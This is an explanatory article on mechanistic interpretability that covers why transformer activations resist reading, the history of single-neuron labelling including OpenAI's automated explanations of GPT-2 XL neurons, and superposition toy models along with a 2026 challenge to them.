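# Why language model activations are hard to interpret, and what was learned before they could be translated into text

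## What activations are and why the numbers cannot simply be read

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, one kind of neural network. Between input and output, a transformer computes an enormous number of intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. The word "activation" can mean a single number or a list of numbers that belong together, called a vector.

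Anyone with a copy of a model can print its activations, but it is hard to say what the numbers stand for because nobody chose their meaning. Developers design a training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that stay fixed once training ends) until the predictions are good. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms from activations and weights. They do this partly out of scientific curiosity and partly for safety, because behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and a good answer does not reveal how the model arrived at it.

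Anthropic's 2026 post *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a method that turns activations into readable sentences. Researchers had already spent years on other approaches. They looked at single units, trained classifiers on activations, copied activations from one run into another, and broke them down into learned parts. All of these methods start from the same numbers, which are hard to interpret.

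### From tokens to the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding, in a table. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, each embedding has 1,600 numbers.

The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. A standard layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes another vector of the same length and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps like this, leaving out some rescaling:

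h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector h is the token's *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. After the last layer, an output matrix converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with high scores are the ones likely to come next.

Neurons sit inside the MLP block, whose classic form is

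MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of the matrix W₁ belongs to one neuron. The model multiplies each number in the residual stream by the matching number in that row, adds up the products and adds a constant from b₁. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to the result. The simplest version, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation for this token. Each neuron also has a column in W₂, which the block multiplies by the activation and adds to the residual stream. The row is therefore the pattern the neuron responds to, the column is the pattern it writes, and the activation is how strongly it writes that pattern for a given token.

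### How many numbers there are

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came with a machine-written explanation for each one. (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which tested those explanations, confirms that the model was the XL version.) But every neuron takes a new value at every token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens, perhaps two pages of text, produces about 307 million neuron activations. Reading one per second without sleeping would take nearly ten years. The residual stream adds another 76.8 million numbers, counted only at the end of each layer.

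GPT-2 XL is small by current standards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a family of open models. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 61 layers, and each layer has 385 small MLPs, called experts, with 3,072 neurons apiece, for a total of about 72 million neurons. Each layer runs only seven of its experts for any one token, so the model computes about 1.3 million neuron activations per token and 1.3 billion for the 1,000-token prompt. The remaining neurons, more than 98% of the total, have no value for that token, which is a complication that GPT-2 did not have. The residual stream is also wider than GPT-2 XL's, with four parallel vectors of 7,168 numbers for each token.

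The sheer number of activations makes them inconvenient to read, but would not by itself make them hard to understand. Computers routinely search through billions of numbers, so if each number had a fixed meaning, a long enough index would be enough to interpret them.

### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

There is a short mathematical argument that the residual stream need not have such an index. If the stream held only two numbers, (3, 1), and a neuron's row in W₁ were (2, 1), the neuron would receive 2×3 + 1×1 = 7.

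Suppose we rotate the whole space by a quarter turn, so that every point (x, y) moves to (−y, x). The stream becomes (−1, 3), and the neuron's row becomes (−1, 2). The neuron receives (−1)×(−1) + 2×3 = 7, as before. If we also rotate everything else that reads from or writes to the stream, the model's output stays the same, even though the stream's first coordinate has changed from 3 to −1.

*ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, gives the general recipe. Let R be any rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Multiply each matrix that takes its input from the stream by Rᵀ on the right, and each matrix that writes into the stream by R on the left. Then

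(W₁Rᵀ)(Rh) = W₁h, and Rh + (RW₂)a = R(h + W₂a),

where a is the list of neuron activations. Every neuron receives what it received before, and the stream stays a rotated copy of the original from the first layer to the last. The same R has to apply to the embeddings, to all the layers and to the output matrix. There are infinitely many rotations, so there are infinitely many models that compute the same function with different numbers in their residual streams. If coordinate 217 tracked French text in one of them, it would generally track some mixture of things in another, and no test of the models' outputs could tell the two apart.

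The equations left out normalisation, the rescaling that a transformer applies to the vector before each block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length. Rotation does not change length, so this division does not affect the argument. But the model usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts these gains among the things that tie a model to particular coordinates. The argument still works if we fold the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating. (GPT-2's older kind of normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and neighbouring weights can absorb that step too.) So the argument is exact for the function that the model computes, after some rewriting of the weights.

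Some coordinates in trained residual streams behave differently from the rest, which the theory does not predict. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. They provisionally attributed the difference to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its step size for each weight separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports a direct test on a model with 12 million parameters. The special coordinates appeared with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, which has no such adjustment. This is decent evidence about the cause, but it comes from one very small model. It may not apply to DeepSeek-V4, because DeepSeek trained most of that model's weights with a different algorithm, Muon. Even when a coordinate has unusual statistics,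 nobody knows what it means.

The freedom to rotate seems to matter in practice. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, each trained from a different random start. A set of directions learned from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation fitted to align the two copies, the same set accounted for 85 to 99% of the variation. To a first approximation, the copies' activations had similar geometry but were randomly rotated relative to one another.

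MLP neurons are different because σ acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU turns two neurons with values (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 90 degrees to (1, 3), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1). Because the results differ, we cannot rotate the neurons and compensate by changing the weights. Neurons therefore have a *privileged basis*, meaning that their axes matter to the computation. This made single neurons a sensible first place to look for meaning, but it does not guarantee that any of them has one clear meaning. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to inputs that seem unrelated.

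### Directions and features

Where coordinates are arbitrary, researchers look for *directions*. Suppose a stream has only two numbers, and French text corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one. The dot product measures how far an activation points in that direction, and is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The activation (3, 4) gives 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5, while (4, −3) gives 0.6×4 − 0.8×3 = 0. Both activations have the same length, and the second has the larger first coordinate, but only the first has any component in the French direction. Rotating the activation and the arrow together leaves the dot product unchanged, so directions can be meaningful even when individual coordinates are not.

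A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the activations represent. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions. In its strong form it applies to every feature, and an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The weak form claims this only for some features. Barez and colleagues find good support for it. Simple classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a suitable vector to the activations often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. They cite evidence against the strong form from features that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting groups of dimensions, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

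Even where the hypothesis holds, researchers still have to find the directions that correspond to features. A space of 1,600 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and the equation above doesn't identify the φs or limit their number to 1,600. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), the directions must overlap, and a dot product with one of them also includes contributions from some of the others.

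### Meaning that is spread out and depends on context

Sharkey and colleagues argue that the parts in an engineer's diagram of a transformer are not the parts of its reasoning, and that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) or layers. Refusal is one example. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not make the direction the only representation of refusal, since other layers and components may also represent it. Researchers who find one place where a model represents a property have no easy way to know how many others there are.

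The model's next word also reveals little about the rest of the activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimates that, on tightly constrained prompts, the part of the residual stream that matters for the output scores occupies fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands.

Activations are also hard to interpret because the same word can have very different ones in different contexts. The embedding table has one vector for "bank", whether the text is about money or rivers. In "the river bank", attention can add information from "river" to the vector for "bank". This can't happen in "the bank of the river", because GPT-2 works from left to right and "river" comes after "bank". The information that distinguishes the two meanings can only appear at a later token. A meaning may therefore appear at a different word from the one a human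 reader would associate it with.

The meaning of a direction may also change with depth. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* cites measurements by Bhattacharya and Kolli, who split the change from each layer to the next into a rigid rotation and a remainder. If the coordinate frame rotates between layers, a direction that stands for French at layer 10 may stand for something else at layer 30.

### The missing answer key

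Researchers might overcome these difficulties with time if they could check their guesses. Someone who trains a program to recognise dogs has labelled photographs to check it against, but nobody has a list of activations with their true meanings. As Anthropic says of its own translation method, nobody can directly check whether an explanation of an activation is right, because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

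OpenAI gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that activates on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. Both explanations fit the same activations, so to choose between them a researcher has to look at how the neuron affects the rest of the model. Even then, a third explanation may fit.

Researchers test interpretations of activations indirectly. They check whether an interpretation predicts when a neuron will be active, or whether changing the activation changes the output as the interpretation implies. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applies both tests. The results can differ, because a neuron may reliably track a concept without affecting how the model handles it. Researchers also test their methods on small models built with a known mechanism, but a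 method that works on those may not work on a model whose mechanism nobody designed.

Careful work on small networks can also go wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which generalize arithmetic operations such as addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. If explaining small networks with exactly defined tasks can take three attempts, confident explanations of large networks should be treated with caution.

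The right answer may also be one that people would not think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and they would have found nothing if they had searched for the carrying of digits.

### Thin and situational findings

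Under these conditions a finding about activations can be true and still disappoint, in two ways.

A finding is *thin* if it conveys little of an activation's content. For example, a classifier might take the activation at the end of a paragraph, output "French", and be right every time. But it would give the same output whether the paragraph was a recipe or a threat, and whether the model was about to translate it or refuse.

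A finding is *situational* if researchers have shown it only for particular prompts or for a single task, dataset or model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to make its text less toxic. The vector may work well on the test set but fail on new slang or in another language.

A finding can have either fault without the other. A classifier that worked in every model would still give a one-word answer, while a detailed diagram of how a model completed one sentence may not explain how it completes another. Barez and colleagues see roughly this trade-off among existing methods. The methods that need little computing power and are relatively robust tend to give coarse answers, while the fine-grained ones can need more computing power than is practical for the largest models.

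## Looking for the meaning of single neurons

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a lot of text through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token. Researchers then sort the passages by their highest activation, read the ten or twenty at the top (the *top-activating examples*) and try to name what they have in common. If all of these passages mention a weekday, researchers label the neuron "days of the week".

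Researchers were inspecting neurons one by one before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 of recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one step at a time. Researchers found some neurons in these networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line, although nobody had trained the networks to do so.

### The sentiment neuron and the knowledge neurons

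The best-known early find was reported in OpenAI's 2017 paper *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units' activations to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and found that it relied mostly on one unit. On film reviews, that unit alone gave about 92% accuracy, against about 93% for all 4,096. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, the reviews came out favourable or unfavourable to match.

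This is good evidence about that unit, because it both tracked sentiment and affected the output. But sentiment is unusually useful for a network to learn from product reviews, because whether the writer likes the product helps predict many of the words that follow. The result also gave little information about the other 4,095 units.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues asked whether individual neurons hold facts. They gave sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" to BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. For each MLP neuron, they estimated how much the probability of the right answer rose as the neuron's activation went from zero to its actual value. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly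 30% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about as much.

Niu and colleagues disputed the name "knowledge neurons" in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They showed that the same procedure also finds neurons for grammatical patterns, such as whether "this" or "these" goes with a noun, which few people would call knowledge of a fact. Changing those neurons shifted the probabilities but often did not change the model's preferred word. The measured effects still hold, but these findings weaken the inference from "these neurons make 'Dublin' more likely in this sentence" to "these neurons store the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland".

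### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the basic procedure on four collections of text instead of one: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. Together these contained 624,712 sentences.

They used "neurons" to mean the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a marker at the start of each sentence. These are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP, so the result may not apply to those units.

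The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they were statements of historical events that began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

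To find out how common this was, the researchers looked at sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. Both judges found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons and in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the same space showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets, as expected if the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary.

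Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from different collections occupy different regions of the space, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and have something in common, even if the direction has no meaning. In a different collection, the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different group. The judges also contributed to the illusion, since some were much more inclined than others to see a pattern.

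Some meanings did carry over between collections. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would have produced almost none. BERT therefore does have directions with a stable meaning, but a pattern found in one collection usually does not hold in all four.

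This is the clearest case of a situational finding, although it comes from one model and mainly concerns its last layer. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies MLP neurons that consistently promote one particular next token, argues that the problem may not affect some neurons. It draws its examples from a mixture of sources, but acknowledges that a neuron might still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text.

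### Labelling every neuron automatically

A language model has too many neurons for people to interpret each one by reading examples. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps.

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave GPT-4 the tokens, each paired with its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

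**Simulate.** GPT-4 then received the description and some other excerpts, without the real activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be for each token, from 0 to 10.

**Score.** The score is the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here i runs over the tokens, and s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

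Suppose the description is "days of the week", but the neuron really responds only to "Monday". With invented activations, a five-token text might look like this:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| shops | 0 | 0 |
| close | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 10 | 10 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 2 and 4. The numerator is 8 + 8 + 48 + 8 − 12 = 60, and the two sums of squares are 120 and 80. The score is 60/√9,600, or about 0.61. If the text had stopped after "and", this wrong description would have scored a perfect 1.

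Correlation was a cheap stand-in for a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as the method's gold standard. In that test, the researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated values) / (change with the neuron's average value)

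A description scores 1 if the replacement makes no difference, and 0 if it does no better than always using the average. The team found that the two scores agreed reasonably well, and mostly used correlation.

### How many neurons had good explanations

Most explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data, reports an average score of 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the prediction can account for, so an explanation that scored 0.15 accounted for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activations.

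OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, the level at which it considered most of a neuron's strongest activity explained. A later count found about 1,700, only 0.6% of the total. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, gives a higher share in his later essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, about 1.7% of neurons by the team's "most generous measure".

The neurons with the highest scores were mostly in the early layers, and scores fell with depth. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. Scores also fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models, which was a setback because the project's purpose was to find safety problems in the largest ones.

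### Testing the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues used new text to test 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They built sentences containing words that fitted each explanation and checked whether the neuron became active. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether those tokens fitted the explanation.

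When a word fitted the explanation, the neuron was active 64% of the time (the precision). The explanation covered 50% of the cases where the neuron was active (the recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" but not to "herself". Within this top group, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

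The Monday example explains the gap. The original score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about one of the two years, but the score will drop only if "2001" appears in the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, makes a related complaint about broad explanations. A simulator could mark the word "stop" as active in every context and still get a high correlation, even if the neuron's response to the word depends on the context.

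Huang and colleagues' test is strict in counting any activation above zero as active, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. Someone who cares only about strong responses might reasonably discount some of those misses. The failure on "Thursday" is harder to excuse because, according to the label, the neuron should clearly respond there.

Vague wording in the explanations was also a problem. More than 30% of the explanations in the full dataset contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to 1995, which makes the label hard to disprove.

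Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. Suppose we run the model on the same prompt again, but replace some neurons' activations with the ones they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well the concept explained them, according to GPT-4, and replaced the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting from the top of the ranking.

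On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 picked changed the output about as much as neurons chosen at random. Only the labels for numbers did better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much stronger effects: in the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the total effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered to these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them. Even the better method used hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

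### Why an explanation might score badly

One possible cause is that the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example, according to Cammarata, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A short description of such a neuron may cover only part of what it responds to. Alternatively, the inputs might share something that people have no word for. OpenAI listed both possibilities among the limits of its method, and a list of puzzling examples is not enough to tell which is true.

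Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions reached an average score of 0.718 in layer 10, where neurons averaged 0.147. GPT-4 could evidently write high-scoring explanations for some directions in that layer, which suggests that the neurons were partly responsible for their own low scores. However, the comparison favours the directions, because the search optimised them for the same score used to evaluate them.

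A weak explainer can also produce a low score for a simple neuron. OpenAI found that better models wrote better explanations, and that scores improved when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its answer. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but theirs scored low as well. Lee and colleagues tested simpler prompts, which showed the explainer the plain text and a list of the most active tokens. On randomly chosen neurons, the best of these prompts raised the average score of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor, from 0.096 to 0.125. GPT-4's average went from 0.121 to 0.124, which was not a significant change. If the explainer had been the main obstacle, one would expect GPT-4 to keep some advantage once both models had a good prompt. However, the simulator may have limited both models' scores, because Lee and colleagues had to use a version of GPT-3.5 for that step.

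Looking only at top examples can lead to a poor explanation even when the neuron is simple and the explainer is good. The strongest activations may all come from one narrow context, such as weekdays in opening hours, while the neuron responds more weakly to weekdays everywhere. Showing the explainer some weaker activations too could correct this, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* notes that doing so lowered the scores in OpenAI's experiments. The lower scores don't prove that the explanations got worse, because half of the excerpts used for scoring also came from the top, so the score depended heavily on describing the neuron's strongest activations and little on describing the rest.

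People can also be too easily satisfied by an explanation. In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the authors compared GPT-4's explanations with activations in OpenAI's online viewer. They rated the explanations written with the original prompt 4.4 out of 5 on average, but explanations written with the same prompt for neurons from the same group had an average simulation score of only 0.23.

The 2023 results could not show how much each cause contributed, because the neurons, the explainers and the choice of excerpts all affected the same score. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reopened the question when it reported much better descriptions of neurons in a newer model.

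## Why neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts: superposition and the 2026 challenge to it

The neuron that did most to convince researchers that networks mix unrelated concepts is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out to explain this model neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* (2020). The neuron, deep in the model, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts.

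Some of the model's neurons were much easier to understand. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the same project, examined a family of neurons that respond to curved edges and found no meaningful second function in any of them. But the team could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer.

The project also found a circuit that seemed to explain the mixing. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the car signal appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a way to use fewer neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, the network can store "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, and later layers can recover it. They called this superposition.

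### The toy model

Researchers couldn't check that account directly because they had no list of the features InceptionV1 represented. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by training tiny networks on invented data whose features they knew.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

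h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the smaller space. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of h with each direction. It then adds a constant from b, which is often negative and so works as a threshold, and applies ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over many inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the researchers also chose.

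The most important setting is the sparsity S. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so at high sparsity most features are absent from most inputs.

With five features and two dimensions, the results depended heavily on the sparsity S. When every feature was always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions.

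### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon consists of five arrows of length one, A to E, at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The dot product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. The threshold in this example is 0.31. The table shows the dot products, and what remains after applying the threshold and ReLU, when A is active alone and when A and C are active together, each at full strength.

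| Feature | A alone: dot product | A alone: final reading | A and C: dot product | A and C: final reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is active, the network reads back only A, but with a value of 0.69 instead of 1. The network can correct this by making every arrow about 20% longer and raising the threshold to match.

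When A and C are active together, the network reads back B, which was not in the input. This happens because the arrows for A and C add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly at B, halfway between them. When neighbours such as A and B are active together, the network correctly reads back both.

Sparsity matters because it determines how often two features that are not neighbours are active together. If each feature is independently active in 1% of inputs, then among inputs with any active feature, only about one in a hundred has exactly two that are not neighbours. The network can then represent three extra features with only occasional mistakes. If each feature is active half the time, such pairs are as common as single features, and the mistakes outweigh the benefit of the pentagon.

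If the two dimensions are neurons, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. It responds to all five features, as a polysemantic neuron would. Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives the layer a privileged basis. These networks tended to represent a feature with its own neuron at low sparsity, but mixed features within neurons at high sparsity.

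According to the summary in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the most common and important features in such toy models get dedicated neurons, while rarer or less important ones are increasingly represented in superposition. The study also reported clear examples of both in real language models, including a neuron for French text and another that responded to six unrelated short phrases.

Finding a mixed neuron does not prove that superposition caused it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become mixed. The simplest needs only two features in two dimensions. If the features' directions are perpendicular but lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though the network has room for both and they never interfere. The toy models showed that networks can use superposition, and that they do so when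 features are sparse and dimensions are limited, but not whether superposition explained the cat and car neuron.

### Why researchers thought they had to untangle neurons first

If superposition is the cause, a neuron's activation is hard to interpret even with a complete list of what the neuron responds to. In the pentagon, a value of 0.31 on the first neuron could mean B at full strength, E at full strength or A at about a third. Nobody can tell which without knowing the other neuron's value and all five directions.

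The grouping is also arbitrary. Five equally important and equally common features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and all 12 work equally well. So A being next to B is no evidence that they have anything in common, and looking for what the neuron's inputs share won't explain why it responds to them.

So researchers concluded that they had to find the directions before they could study anything else. They trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to estimate those directions from many activations. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* still described concepts as combinations of neurons, so that neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

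### Rereading the cat and car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, published an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

He had seen the images that most activate the cat and car neuron hundreds of times. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he describes wondering for a few seconds what single thing they might have in common, and deciding almost at once that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan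 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The negative cases are more persuasive, because a person can find some resemblance between almost any two pictures. If the neuron responds to a V shape, some animals' faces should fail to activate it, and apparently they do. It is less obvious how the cat legs fit in. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the underlying feature they share. That is a weaker claim than saying it detects any V. The shape may explain why one neuron responds to both cats and cars without fully describing what the neuron does.

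He reports more than a hundred similar neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. He thinks researchers had missed them because they were trying to describe neurons with nouns.

Cammarata also withdrew his reading of the circuit that spread "car" over dog neurons. If the network were storing the car there, a later layer would have to read the combination back out, and he says that none does. He knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. If he is right, the original example of superposition in a real network was a mistake, but the toy models never depended on it.

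### Retraining InceptionV1

The essay's strongest evidence is an experiment in which Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements from later models, keeping its size and training data the same. He suspected that its last layer was hard to read because of flaws in the architecture that later designs had fixed for other reasons. Almost none of that layer's neurons had been easy to interpret in the original model, but he puts the share at 99 to 100% in the retrained one.

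He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If the superposition account were right, one would expect the smallest networks to mix the most unrelated concepts instead.

These results are evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons made the last layer unreadable, because the problem went away while the number of neurons stayed the same. They do not quite rule out superposition in the retrained network. Elhage and colleagues found that a toy network that is short of space sometimes merges features that tend to occur together into a shared direction, so a network can have both broad categories and superposition.

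In 2022, Anthropic tried a different nonlinear function, called SoLU, in its language models. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, reports that the change made more neurons interpretable but may have made other features even harder to find. The summary presents this as moderate evidence for superposition. A network with interpretable neurons could still represent some features as combinations of neurons, which inspecting the neurons one at a time would not reveal.

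### Recursive generalization

Even a network with a good architecture has neurons that appear to do several things. Cammarata attributes most of these neurons to a process he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron comes to respond to one thing, then to something related to it, then to something related to that. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

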